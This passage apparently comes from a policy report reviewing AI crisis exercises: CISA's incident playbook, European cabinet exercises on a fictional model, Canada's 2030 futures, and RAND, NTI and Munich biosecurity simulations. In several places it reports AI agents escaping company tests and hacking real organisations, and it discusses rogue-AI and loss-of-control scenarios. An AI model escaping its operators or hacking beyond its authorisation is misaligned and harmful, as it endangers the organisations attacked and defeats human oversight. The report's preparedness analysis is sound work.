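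The work was still at an early stage ten months later, in May 2026, when Raunak and Cihon gave a presentation subtitled "Sketching the Problem Space" at a NIST workshop on AI incidents. They planned two workstreams, one to update existing cybersecurity practices for attacks on AI and another to write recommendations for misuse and malfunction. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) also drew on the playbook's definition, for incidents in which AI is the victim or target. The definition is the part of the playbook that most clearly influenced later government work.

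NIST, NSA and CISA issued the October guidance after a summer in which several companies' agents had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations. The guidance cites cybersecurity standards as its foundations, and its introduction does not credit the 2024 exercises. The real escapes probably did more than the exercises to prompt the government to write instructions for incidents in which the AI is the intruder.

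### Cuts at CISA

The playbook depends on people at CISA who can receive a report, understand it and call the right companies. JCDC has few federal employees and relies on contractors for much of its daily work. A large contract expired on 25 July 2025, two days after the White House released the Action Plan, because the Department of Homeland Security had not renewed it in time. One person familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive that the number of JCDC contractors from the firm that held the contract fell from more than 100 to ten. The contractors had written memos, arranged meetings and maintained relations with other agencies.

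More cuts followed that October. Axios' *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency* (2025) reported that the Department of Homeland Security was laying off about 176 people, most or all of them apparently at CISA. By May 2026, CISA had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025. It had not replaced its chief AI officer, had no permanent director, and was not among the agencies given early access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities.

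An industry source told Axios that the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to share intelligence with at CISA, a problem the first exercise had helped to solve. Contacts made at a tabletop exercise last only as long as the people stay in their jobs, which is a good reason to repeat even a successful exercise every year or so.

CISA's role in AI policy has also shrunk. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found that the agency was absent from the government's latest AI security project in October. It was still missing from public discussion of the task force a month later. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that without CISA the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators, whom CISA had brought into its second exercise.

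However, CISA told staff in 2026 that it planned to hire more than 300 people for essential roles. It helped write the October guidance, and its alert about AI-driven attacks shows that it was still responding to incidents in November. The agency also gave staff new instructions on what senior officials need to know about major risks and its ability to respond (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*). Some experts doubted that CISA was very effective at protecting infrastructure even before the cuts, so restoring its old size wouldn't necessarily make the playbook work.

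### An exercise for emergency services

The CISA exercises brought together national agencies and large companies. The month the playbook came out, the Center for AI Policy (2025), a Washington organisation that campaigned for AI safety rules, held a much smaller tabletop exercise with Fairfax County, Virginia, on what AI could do to local services. It took place on 30 January 2025 in the centre where several agencies run public safety, transport and emergency management for the county.

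The participants came from public safety agencies, federal agencies and national associations of emergency workers. They heard presentations on how AI was improving, then discussed scenarios built around existing AI tools. The organisers concentrated on threats they expected within six to 12 months. They were concerned about attacks that delayed an emergency response or shut systems down for long periods, and about AI undermining public trust in emergency workers.

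Such an attack might need little AI. In an invented example, ten call-takers who spend three minutes on each call can answer 200 calls an hour, which is enough if 120 real callers ring in that time. If someone also uses AI voices to place 150 convincing false calls, 70 callers are still waiting at the end of the hour, and the staff can't tell which of them have real emergencies.

CISA's playbook would do little to help that centre, because the attackers are using AI as a tool and the telephone system they overload may contain no AI. CISA could still warn other counties if it heard about the calls, but the centre's staff would need help within minutes. They would benefit more from a prior agreement with a neighbouring county to take overflow calls, or with telephone companies to trace and block the source.

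Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, said the discussions should be a "wake-up call" because the threat from AI was outpacing preparedness. His organisation was an advocacy group for stronger AI policy, and its announcement lists no specific failures that the scenarios exposed, so his claim rests mainly on his own judgement. Brian Fontes, the head of the National Emergency Number Association, was more measured, and wanted emergency services to be proactive about AI's promise as well as build resilience to its risks.

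## What have governments outside the United States rehearsed?

In three European exercises, senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members who had to consider how far to act against an AI developer that their own government had funded. Shamir and colleagues ran the sessions using RAND's "Day After" method. The scenario drew on the International AI Safety Report (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), whose advisory panel includes nominees from all three countries.

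The scenario began with criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. Players had trouble deciding whether this was a crisis, because companies and hospitals face cyberattacks every day and it is hard to say which attack in a rising series should involve the cabinet. Nobody had agreed on a trigger beforehand, so players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding.

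### How an open-weight rival changes the crisis

In the first turn, the government could try to work through FlowGPT's developer. In the second, a competitor released an open-weight model with the same capabilities and few safeguards. Shamir and colleagues say this release removed the government's earlier leverage. Each of the obvious measures would be much less effective after it.

A government can put pressure on FlowGPT's developer because the developer needs the government's money and goodwill. The company behind the rival may be in another country and have no obligation to the government. Even if it wanted to help, it could do little more than take the model off its own website and stop publishing new versions, and copies that criminals had already downloaded would keep working.

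Access limits work only if the developer runs the model on its own computers, as most companies that sell access do. The developer could then close suspicious accounts, check customers' identities or reserve the most dangerous functions for approved security firms. But nobody needs an account to run an open-weight model. Suppose that limits on FlowGPT would stop 80 of the 100 gangs using it. If 70 of those 80 switch to its open-weight rival, the limits stop only ten, and they still inconvenience FlowGPT's honest customers just as much, including some who would be using it to find flaws in their own networks.

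Monitoring would also be harder with the open-weight model. FlowGPT's developer could look for signs of an attack in customers' requests and give its records to the police. Those records would help the cabinet judge whether the problem was growing. With the open-weight model, investigators would have to start from the victims, some of whom would never report an attack.

The developer could also strengthen FlowGPT's safeguards overnight for every user, but criminals who had downloaded the rival model could keep the old version or retrain it to remove its few safeguards.

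The government could still slow criminals down by asking websites to remove the model and cloud companies to check who was renting powerful chips. These steps would hinder a small gang more than a rich one with its own machines. The release would also help officials, who could download the model and test it without anyone's permission. In the first turn, they had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT's risks and relied on what the developer chose to tell them. But a government without qualified testers would be little better off in the second turn.

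Players' proposals for protecting critical infrastructure ranged from restricting access to FlowGPT to simulating attacks on important systems. In the second turn, the designers introduced an equally capable open-weight model. Simulated attacks would still be useful at that point, since a utility that finds and repairs a flaw is safer whichever model criminals use. Restricting FlowGPT mainly gains time for such repairs before a comparable open-weight model appears, so the restrictions would be far more useful if a real rival took a year to arrive.

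### When the government has funded the company

The state had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer as a national champion, a company it hoped would compete with foreign rivals. Restraining the company meant admitting that state oversight had failed and accepting the political and economic damage of acting against a strategic asset.

This gives ministers a reason to wait, and the lack of independent testing makes waiting easier to justify. The developer has an interest in calling the risk manageable, and ministers who approved the investment have an interest in believing it, so the cabinet could act too late even if both are honest.

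The second turn makes the conflict worse because the developer can now argue that restricting FlowGPT would only drive customers to a more dangerous competitor. That argument is partly right, but the developer would probably make it even if it were wrong. A cabinet could reduce the conflict by giving the decision to a minister who had no part in the investment, with advice from testers whose budget does not depend on the developer's success.

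Players wanted developers to share information regularly, and Shamir and colleagues note that funding and procurement would give a government leverage to obtain it. A funding contract could, for example, require the company to report serious misuse within a day. The state would do best to set its conditions before it paid, as with the support that players discussed in Two Moonshots. However, these conditions would not bind the maker of the open-weight rival.

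### What the players wanted in place beforehand

Players wanted governments to agree in advance on thresholds for treating an AI incident as a national crisis. Counting attacks would be simple but misleading, since a thousand failed break-ins matter less than one that closes a region's hospitals. A threshold based on lost services, such as several hospitals turning away emergency patients on the same day, would avoid this problem and would work before anyone knew whether the attackers had used AI. But this threshold would be reached late, so a government might call ministers together at an earlier sign, such as a test in which a model broke into a typical utility without help, and reserve emergency powers for the later threshold.

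National agencies in the exercise had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so they could not decide whom to help first. Players wanted systematic reviews of cyber defence to fill this gap, which was much like the one RAND's players found in Robot Insurgency.

The players found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence. A water company can act on a message telling it which remote-access program to switch off, but not on a general alert about AI. A general alert naming FlowGPT might also advertise it to criminals who had not tried it.

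International cooperation was harder to arrange, because negotiations took too long once the crisis had begun. Players wanted frameworks that governments could activate quickly. They also discussed whether to keep intelligence about the threat within a small group of trusted allies or share it widely, even with potential adversaries. Wide sharing makes more sense against criminals than against a hostile state, since criminals may attack companies in rival countries too. But a list of unrepaired flaws would help any government that wanted to exploit them.

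Between 45 and 60 officials took part, if nobody attended twice. All were senior government policymakers, so these sessions are better evidence of what real decision-makers would ask than the Robot Insurgency runs, in which most players were analysts. The published summary combines the three sessions and does not compare the countries.

The organisers already had views on some of these questions. Shamir had co-written *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which called for a European preparedness plan. The UK AI Security Institute, a partner in the exercises, evaluates AI models, so it is unsurprising that the findings include a need for independent evaluation. The players' long argument over whether they were in a crisis is more persuasive, because it arose during play and took up their time.

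### Canada's five futures

At the Canadian workshop of March 2025, participants split into groups to discuss what different kinds of AI would mean for national security in 2030, but they had no simulated attack to stop. Cass-Beggs and da Mota had sent them a background paper in advance.

The organisers built the futures from three questions: how capable AI would be, whether people could control it, and how many companies or countries would be at the frontier. Five levels of capability, two of control and three of competition give 30 combinations. They chose five, mostly extreme ones, because they thought governments neglected such futures.

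| Future in 2030 | Assumption | A danger the groups discussed | A proposal from the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | AI is only slightly better than in 2026, but more reliable and widely used | Many organisations depend on the same systems, which adversaries can target | Invest in systems that resist AI-enabled attacks |
| Precarious Precipice | AI is just short of AGI and mostly controllable | People permanently lose the skills to do automated work by hand | Report incidents as aviation does |
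| Hypercompetition | Rival companies or states control superintelligences | One side misjudges the other's strength and attacks first | Agree on how rivals will share information |
| Hyperpower | One company or state controls the only superintelligence | An adversary launches a nuclear strike before the gap grows | Make international agreements before anyone builds it |
| Rogue ASI | Nobody can control a superintelligence | Human extinction, or social collapse caused by extreme countermeasures | Prevent it by agreement, and prepare stockpiles and manual backups |

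Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider the superintelligence futures the most urgent to prepare for. They argue that even a 5 per cent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible for a government to have no plan. This is a convincing case for planning, which is cheap. It is less helpful for choosing among expensive measures, because preparations for other unlikely disasters would compete for the same money.

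They included no future in which AI was mostly uncontrollable but less capable than a superintelligence, partly because control seemed more feasible for weaker systems. Precarious Precipice does allow for some agents slipping out of control. But AI agents far short of superintelligence escaped from company tests in the summer of 2026, so such a future now looks like one of the most useful to explore.

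Two groups each imagined one country controlling the only superintelligence. The group that considered Chinese control identified no benefits, and some participants called it the worst thing that could happen. The group that considered American control discussed possible benefits but also feared that the United States might use its advantage to strike its adversaries. When someone asked what would happen if political changes in Washington altered the alliance, some participants suggested that Canada could only hope to be on the Americans' good side.

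That answer shows that a middle power faces a different problem from the players in RAND's American exercises. Players in Two Moonshots could fund a leading AI company or negotiate with Beijing as an equal, while Canada may have to live with a system it neither built nor regulates. Cass-Beggs and da Mota therefore recommend that, if the leading AI powers won't cooperate, other governments lay the foundations for agreements those powers could join later.

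One participant observed that the riskiest futures were those in which the fewest people controlled superintelligence. In the second turn of the European exercises, the danger grew when anyone could download the model. These concerns are compatible, because several accountable institutions could share control of a powerful system and check one another without releasing it to criminals. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend both stronger checks on whoever controls the most advanced AI and limits on the spread of systems that could help attackers cause catastrophic harm.

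### From recommendations to a rehearsed response

Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide their recommendations into "no regrets" actions, which would help in most or all of the futures, and "necessary bets", which would matter mainly in one. The no-regrets actions include monitoring AI incidents, protecting whistleblowers, securing digital systems against attack and keeping physical copies of important knowledge in case of an internet shutdown. The Canadian test for these actions is harder than the one RAND's players used, because the actions have to make sense whichever way the technology develops, rather than just whoever caused the attack.

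They suggest that governments may need to start on both lists as soon as possible, but some of the bets conflict. They recommend removing regulatory obstacles to speed up AI adoption in AI Stall, but international limits on overall adoption, if necessary, in Precarious Precipice. A government could prepare both policies but not fully carry out both, so it would need to decide what evidence would make it switch from one to the other.

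In the closing session, participants called for international monitoring of AI capabilities, with measurable milestones and a planned response to each. The European players also wanted triggers agreed in advance. This agreement is more informative than agreement between two RAND exercises would be, because the Canadian organisers used a different method and didn't put anyone in the middle of a crisis.

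Exploring scenarios helps people notice dangers and policies they had not considered, and gives them time to disagree about what the future might look like. Rehearsing a response shows whether particular people can carry out particular tasks under pressure. For instance, the Canadian group on rogue superintelligence recommended "kill switches" for AI agents. Participants in a rehearsal would have to work out who could use one in the middle of the night, whether that person had legal authority, and what would happen to a hospital that depended on the agent.

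A government could combine the Canadian workshop's idea of milestones with an exercise like the European ones. Officials might first write down a specific milestone and name the minister who must act when AI reaches it. They could then give players ambiguous test results and see whether the players agreed that AI had reached the milestone. Neither the workshop nor the European exercises did this.

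The Network for Strategic Analysis' *What security benefits or risks should the government of Canada consider* later said the Privy Council Office's exercise concluded that governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman AI within five years. That overstates the official commitment, since Cass-Beggs and da Mota say their report does not necessarily reflect the views of all participants or their organisations. The network also notes that more than 30 members of Canada's Parliament from several parties have called superintelligence a national security priority.

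Governments have continued to develop AI scenarios since then. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026) offers four to help officials question their assumptions. Staff from Policy Horizons, the government's foresight organisation, had led two of the workshop's groups. The UK's Government Office for Science produced five scenarios for 2030, ranging from slower progress than people expect to a rapid take-off, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). Such scenarios can improve long-term policy, but they don't give officials practice in making decisions during an emergency.

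### The United Kingdom and Singapore

The UK AI Security Institute helped develop crisis exercises for three other countries, but the British government does not appear to have published an account of a domestic exercise on a crisis caused by AI. Narayan (2026), a junior technology minister, was asked in Parliament how the government coordinates preparedness for loss of control across departments. In the written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan described the institute's research and a fund of up to £27 million for work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act according to human goals. Narayan named no exercise or body that would coordinate an emergency response. The government does recognise the danger, since Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that the technology department's AI risk register includes loss of control.

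Some preparation may be happening in private. As the institute's senior AI risk manager, Peter Wallich helped prepare the UK government for advanced AI risks, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*.

The UK already runs national exercises far larger than any of the AI exercises. It has committed to an annual exercise that involves ministers, local responders and businesses. Jarvis (2025), in *Emergencies*, describes the 2025 pandemic exercise, with thousands of participants and every government department. The government plans to hold its largest home defence exercise in decades in 2027, on "hybrid" attacks that fall short of conventional war. Manx Radio's *UK will run the biggest home defence exercise in decades next year* reports that these could include cyberattacks and sabotage, though the government had not specified the threats.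 An AI-enabled attack would easily fit such a scenario.

British researchers have also explored how AI might help in a crisis that people cause. RUSI's *Using AI in an Intelligence Context Future Scenario Workshop* describes a February 2024 event where participants considered how intelligence agencies might use AI in 2040. In the scenario, worsening relations between Roland, a technically advanced power, and Islay, a neighbouring island state, lead to conflict.

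In Singapore, a member of parliament asked whether the government had studied the possibility of "sentient" AI developing in the country's networks, and what safeguards it had against damage to defence, finance and transport. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) replied that there was no evidence that today's systems are sentient and that it had not conducted studies specifically on sentient AI. But sentience is a poor test of the danger. An AI agent can shut down a railway without being sentient, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota define their futures by what AI can do, leaving open whether it is sentient. A question about agents acting without authority would have been more useful for emergency planning.

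### The European Union and NATO

In June 2026, more than 5,000 people took part in Cyber Europe, a two-day exercise led by the EU's cybersecurity agency. In the scenario, attackers compromised port logistics and navigation systems, halted cargo and stopped trains at borders, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises*. Participants also faced ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays.

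Criminals with a model like FlowGPT might carry out these kinds of attack, and a railway company would need to restart its trains whether or not the attacker had used AI. Cyber Europe therefore gives operators practice that would be useful in an AI crisis. But it centred on transport networks, and a cabinet facing FlowGPT would also have to decide what to do about the model and its developer.

The European Commission reported on a third "joint testing exercise" by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that study advanced AI, which tested AI agents for cybersecurity risks, fraud, and leaks of sensitive information. Despite the name, this was a technical evaluation of models and didn't rehearse decisions by ministers. It is still relevant to the European players' concerns because shared methods for testing agents could help governments check a developer's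 claims.

NATO has experimented with using AI to run wargames. Its Joint Warfare Centre in Norway held its first AI-enabled wargame experiment, Frontlines of Rasputitsa, on 28 November 2025. According to the centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025), the aim was to find out whether people and AI could work together in military wargaming. The same month, the American National Security Institute ran a game about an Arctic crisis with defence attachés from NATO countries. Its *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes the game as a test of whether an AI system could credibly play a hostile state, much as Red Kraken played China against members of Congress.

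Ma and Ummettala (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, want NATO to keep using Ukraine's experience of cyber and information attacks when it designs exercises. They also recommend more exercises with Australia, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, to practise joint responses to China as well as Russia. Partners in Asia would also be valuable in a crisis like the one in the European exercises, because an open-weight model would spread across both regions at once and criminals could rent computers in either.

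NATO could also use an AI player to represent an AI system that had escaped its operators, a role that nobody played in Robot Insurgency. The designers would first have to choose the escaped system's goals and capabilities, and the result would depend heavily on those choices.

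## What do exercises on AI-enabled biological threats show?

RAND's Viral Uplift scenario begins when someone accidentally releases a virus made with AI, causing a global pandemic. Several governments and non-state groups are also racing to acquire similar weapons, so the players have to advise the President on the pandemic while others may be preparing to release another virus on purpose.

RAND ran the exercise ten times, in the same format as its other AGI crisis exercises. The 119 players, about 12 in each run, were senior government officials, analysts and subject experts. According to Shenk and colleagues, the players ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the capability the government needed most. Other proposals included monitoring the spread of biological weapons and strengthening intelligence and counterintelligence.

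These capabilities would give warning at different times. Biological surveillance, the players' top priority, can detect a disease only after it has begun to spread, so it could not have prevented the first outbreak. Intelligence might reveal a weapons programme months before a release, although it would probably miss a careless researcher with no hostile plans.

### The judgments behind the players' advice

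Shenk and colleagues found that the players' recommendations consistently depended on four judgments. One was whether AI is a force multiplier, which makes existing attackers more effective, or a game changer for biological threats. For example, if ten groups can already make a biological weapon and each has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent. If AI doubles each group's chance, the overall chance rises to about 18 per cent. If AI instead gives 200 more groups a 0.5 per cent chance each, it rises to about 67 per cent.

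An intelligence agency can watch ten groups closely, but not 210, most of which it has never heard of. This also affects whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on particular actors. Pursuing known groups makes sense if AI mainly helps them, but restricting models makes more sense if the danger comes from people nobody has identified. Restrictions also affect every honest user, however, and do little once an equally capable open-weight model is available. Neither approach deals well with the accident in the scenario, because a qualified, well-meaning scientist could pass every check and still work in an unsafe laboratory.

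Players also had to judge what would justify retaliation and what might deter others. If the United States threatened to punish accidental releases as harshly as attacks, a government that had caused an accidental release would have a strong reason to hide it, and other countries would lose the days when they could still contain the disease. Retaliating only for deliberate use would avoid this, but an attacker could then call its attack an accident. The President would also have to decide whether an attempt to acquire a biological weapon was enough to justify force.

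The remaining question was how to weigh security against scientific and commercial progress. In a pandemic, security is partly at stake on both sides, because the AI tools that can help someone design a virus can also help others design a vaccine. Strict limits on those tools, meant to prevent an outbreak, could therefore slow the response if one occurred.

### Two exercises in Munich

Two exercises at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders, also included AI in their pandemic scenarios. In both, terrorists used AI to make the virus, and scientists used AI to develop a vaccine faster.

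The first exercise took place in February 2024. According to FP Analytics' *Fighting ‘Smart’ Pandemics* (2024), 24 senior leaders from government, health, security and technology worked in pairs, playing countries such as China, India and Kenya, and organisations such as the World Health Organization (WHO). The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which supports vaccine development, backed the exercise because it regards pandemics as a matter of national and global security as well as health, as Hebbeler explains in *Bringing the 100 Days Mission to the Munich Security Conference*.

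In the first move, a new respiratory disease killed a fifth of the people it infected, and some scientists suspected genetic engineering. A fictional consortium used AI to develop a vaccine, but disinformation campaigns encouraged people to distrust it. Players focused on supplies and public trust. The teams playing India and Africa's public health agency worried about shortages of vaccines and respirators, while the WHO team worked with a fictional AI industry group to spread reliable information.

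In the second move, an anarchist group claimed responsibility. It had recruited disgruntled scientists, stolen materials from a high-security laboratory and used AI to design the virus. The discussion turned to security, and some players began to treat the virus as a weapon of mass destruction. The team playing the UN's disarmament office started an investigation but pointed out that attribution would be difficult because the work and materials came from several countries.

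FP Analytics recommended using AI to detect outbreaks and design treatments, investing steadily in biodefence, spreading vaccine production more widely and raising laboratory safety standards. It also favoured mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, because a design on a computer is harmless until someone physically makes it.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation in Washington, ran the second exercise a year later with money from Open Philanthropy, which also funds RAND's series. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 players with backgrounds in AI, biotechnology, security and public health, including two from Chinese institutions.

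The fictional outbreak started in a country called Ankovia in July 2026. Investigators soon found signs that the virus had been engineered, and by August they had traced it to KILL-9, an extremist group with trained scientists that had posed as a biotechnology start-up. The group had used biological design tools, which are AI systems that learn from biological data and can propose new designs. A year later the virus had caused more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths. The players then acted as an international commission of inquiry and assessed six ways to prevent the misuse of such tools.

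| Option | How the players judged it |
|---|---|
| Managed access, with checks on who may use the most powerful tools | Most promising: moderately to highly effective, feasible and unlikely to hold back science |
| Incentives, such as grants that depend on good biosecurity | Useful, especially within one country |
| Built-in screening of what a tool produces | Medium to high effectiveness, but current technology is immature |
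| Codes of conduct | Easy to introduce, but doubtful against determined attackers |
| Punishments | Sharp disagreement, with doubts about international enforcement |
| Limits on the biological data used to train models | Least support: hard to carry out and potentially harmful to research |

Data limits received a low rating mainly because huge amounts of biological data are already public. The players hardly discussed private data or data not yet produced, which would be much easier to protect. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra favours reserving the datasets most open to misuse for legitimate scientists. Someone could support this narrower measure and still agree with NTI's players that restricting biological data in general would be a mistake.

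Severance and colleagues recommend funding research into safeguards, setting up national AI safety institutes with expertise in biology, sharing good practice through an international platform, and using AI for defence. They suggest the AIxBio Global Forum, which NTI itself established, as the platform. They say the recommendations are their own and may not reflect the players' views.

The players' interests may also have affected the discussion. Two of the 14 worked for Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA, and several players praised that industry's voluntary screening as a model for AI developers. FP Analytics seems to have the stronger argument. It wanted screening to be mandatory, partly because a customer can avoid a careful supplier by going to a careless one.

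Few other organisations seem to have published exercises of this kind. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has run some of the best-known pandemic simulations, but neither it nor any government health agency appears to have published an account of one built around an AI-designed pathogen. The InterAcademy Partnership (2024), a network of science academies, simulated a scientific advisory body for the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. Participants discussed AI's effects on biosecurity as a test topic rather than responding to an outbreak, and the report makes no recommendations.

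### Would earlier warning have helped?

Viral Uplift's players had understandable reasons to want surveillance. It would help against a natural disease, a laboratory accident or an attack, and officials could act on a warning before knowing which it was. It also avoids the arguments about restricting AI companies. Because the session starts after a virus has escaped, players have more reason to ask for help with an outbreak than for a way to prevent one.

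In NTI's scenario, the number of cases rose from about 55,000 to 363,000 between 15 July and 12 August 2026, doubling roughly every ten days. Officials who discovered the outbreak 20 days earlier would have faced about a quarter as many cases. That could let them trace contacts instead of closing a whole city, but only if someone had the authority and staff to act on the early warning.

Deaths rose from 1.5 per cent of cases in July to 7 per cent by the end, because people die some time after falling ill and ventilators ran out. A government that judged the disease by its early death rate would have badly underestimated it. A warning system therefore needs both sensors to detect a new pathogen and experts to assess it.

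*Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) tests the players' preference more directly. It models the cost and performance of detecting an unknown disease by tracking patients' symptoms, using wearable sensors or sampling the environment. Environmental sampling was fastest, followed by wearables, but both lost their advantage when the disease was highly transmissible or caused obvious symptoms, probably because such a disease soon fills hospitals, where doctors would notice it anyway.

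This weakens the case for expensive sensors in a scenario like Viral Uplift if the virus spreads very fast. The sensors would be more useful against a disease that people can carry for weeks without knowing it. Demarsh and colleagues suggest limited pilot projects to find out what the sensors actually cost and how well they perform. That seems wiser than building a national network just because players ranked surveillance first.

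Surveillance also does not cure or protect anyone. At Munich in 2024, players discussed a target of designing, making and deploying vaccines within 100 days. In NTI's scenario, no vaccine is available until day 400, after which the world gives 4 million single doses a day. Distancing and masks reduce the number of people each case infects from 2.4 to 1.44. If nobody were already immune, vaccination would have to protect about 31 per cent of the population, or 2.4 billion people, to bring that number below one. At 4 million doses a day this would take about 600 days, so even a vaccine ready on day 100 would reach most people too late.

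Countries together gave around 40 million vaccine doses a day in mid-2021, whereas Severance and colleagues describe 4 million a day as close to the peak during COVID-19. At the higher rate, the same campaign would take about two months. The scenario is probably too pessimistic on this point, but the comparison shows that factories and distribution matter as much as how fast AI can design a vaccine.

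Physical protection could help sooner. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) examines ways to prepare for especially difficult biological threats. A good respirator can protect a nurse or a power station worker from an airborne virus before anyone has identified it. But a government has to buy respirators in advance, because every other country will want them once the outbreak starts.

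A warning is also wasted if nobody in government is ready to receive it. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) argues that the United States should update its national strategies and restore the White House's capacity to deal with biological threats. This would be cheap compared with a sensor network and useful whether the first warning came from a sensor, a hospital or a spy.

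### How realistic are the assumptions about AI?

The evidence has changed greatly since the first Munich exercise. RAND (2024) had researchers play hostile groups planning biological attacks, and found no significant difference between groups that had help from a language model and groups that didn't. FP Analytics, relying partly on that study, concluded that chatbots offered only limited practical and scientific help and that biological design tools were the more serious long-term risk.

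More recent trials support the scenarios. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) reports that people with modest scientific backgrounds made significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they could use a frontier model, and that this change took only months. Exercise designers can now reasonably assume that AI would help an attacker plan, though a group with an excellent plan could still fail in the laboratory.

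NTI's players disagreed about how hard the laboratory work would remain. Some thought the difficulty of getting equipment and materials, and of learning practical skills that are hard to describe, would still stop many attackers. Others expected language models to guide people through the work, operate the design tools and pass instructions to automated laboratories.

On practical skills, the evidence has moved towards the second group. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, note that AI models can outperform experts on tests of laboratory troubleshooting. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments overestimate unwritten knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can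 do difficult technical work, but it involved chemistry rather than living organisms. Troubleshooting tests also don't show whether a novice could carry out a long biological project, but their results make it unwise for a government to rely on attackers' lack of experience.

Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, says that scientists have recently shown that AI can be used to produce novel viruses. This makes the starting point of Viral Uplift much less speculative than it would have been a few years ago. But a new virus isn't necessarily dangerous to people, and NTI's scenario needs one that spreads easily, kills many of those it infects and overcomes existing immunity. The 2026 evidence supports this severity less strongly than it supports the claim that AI helps with individual steps.

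The accidental release requires fewer assumptions than a deliberate attack, because nobody has to intend to cause a pandemic. The Atlantic Council's *It's not just misuse* (2026) describes accidental releases as already a serious vulnerability as AI expands what biologists can do. More experiments mean more chances for a mistake, even if each experiment is as safe as before. An exercise that considers only terrorists would miss this risk, which is a good reason to use an accident, as RAND did.

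Evidence for a race to acquire AI-made weapons is thinner. Kaelber (2026) writes in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that Anthropic has reported five cases of people hiding their location while trying to get its model Claude to help make pathogens or toxins more dangerous. These cases show interest, but hiding a location does not prove that someone works for a government, since people also do it to use services unavailable where they live. One of NTI's players thought that states needed AI less because they already had access to experts. If so, AI would change the threat from small groups more than the threat from large countries.

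### Restricting models or building resilience

NTI's players favoured managed access, while players in RAND's Viral Uplift put surveillance first, partly because their tasks differed. NTI asked its players, as members of a commission, how to prevent another misuse of design tools, and gave them a list made up mostly of controls. RAND put its players in the middle of a pandemic. Neither result shows how the same people would divide a fixed budget between prevention and response.

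At least one developer already uses managed access. Axios reports that Anthropic does not make protein design and other research biology capabilities generally available in its most capable model. This limits risk while leaving the model's other functions open to ordinary customers. But each developer controls only its own systems. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center finds that safeguards on frontier models are mostly voluntary and that rules on DNA screening do not cover the whole private market. An attacker could therefore look for the developer and the DNA supplier with the weakest controls.

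Resilience doesn't depend on every company behaving well. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) builds a strategy around the idea that a well-prepared country can discourage an attack, and also includes measures for prevention, detection and attribution. A government that wanted to weaken the United States would gain less from releasing a virus if Americans could contain it quickly. The argument is much weaker for KILL-9, whose members had apocalyptic goals and expected to survive in their own compound. Accidents can't be deterred at all. In both cases, resilience could still save lives by limiting the outbreak.

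Elizabeth Cameron, one of NTI's players, also contributed to the Harvard report, and another NTI player, Jane Halton, chairs CEPI. Because these projects draw partly on the same small group of experts, their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of reports suggests, though their conclusions may still be right.

Prevention and resilience work best together because each reduces the harm that the other leaves. Suppose that controls on models and DNA orders prevent 60 per cent of dangerous releases, and that preparation reduces the damage from each remaining release by 60 per cent. Together they leave 16 per cent of the original expected harm, compared with 40 per cent for either alone. If an open-weight model then weakens the controls so that they prevent only 10 per cent of releases, 36 per cent of the harm remains. The controls still help, but a country that relied on them alone would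 be left with 90 per cent.

Researchers who tried to choose specific measures also ended up with a mixture. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) recommends filters on biological design tools and checks before DNA synthesis, as well as better surveillance and attribution. In the workshop described in RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats*, participants also considered how their measures might fail and what each would depend on.

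A developer can restrict a model in a day, but vaccine factories and respirator stockpiles take years to build. Scharfman and Strahle warn that AI may help attackers faster than countries can expand this infrastructure. A sensible government would therefore start with resilience, even if it expected model restrictions to do more good in the short term.

Some restrictions could wait until there was evidence that they were necessary. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, wants clear triggers for action before a crisis rather than voluntary safeguards alone. *From capability uplift to capability governance* gives examples of possible triggers. In one, if an AI agent can turn a general biological goal into a series of laboratory tasks, officials would check whether it can also order materials or control instruments. Developers might then have to require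 human approval before the agent does either. This would leave most research alone, but someone would have to test agents often enough to notice when one reached the trigger.

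## How do the exercises' lessons compare with real AI incidents?

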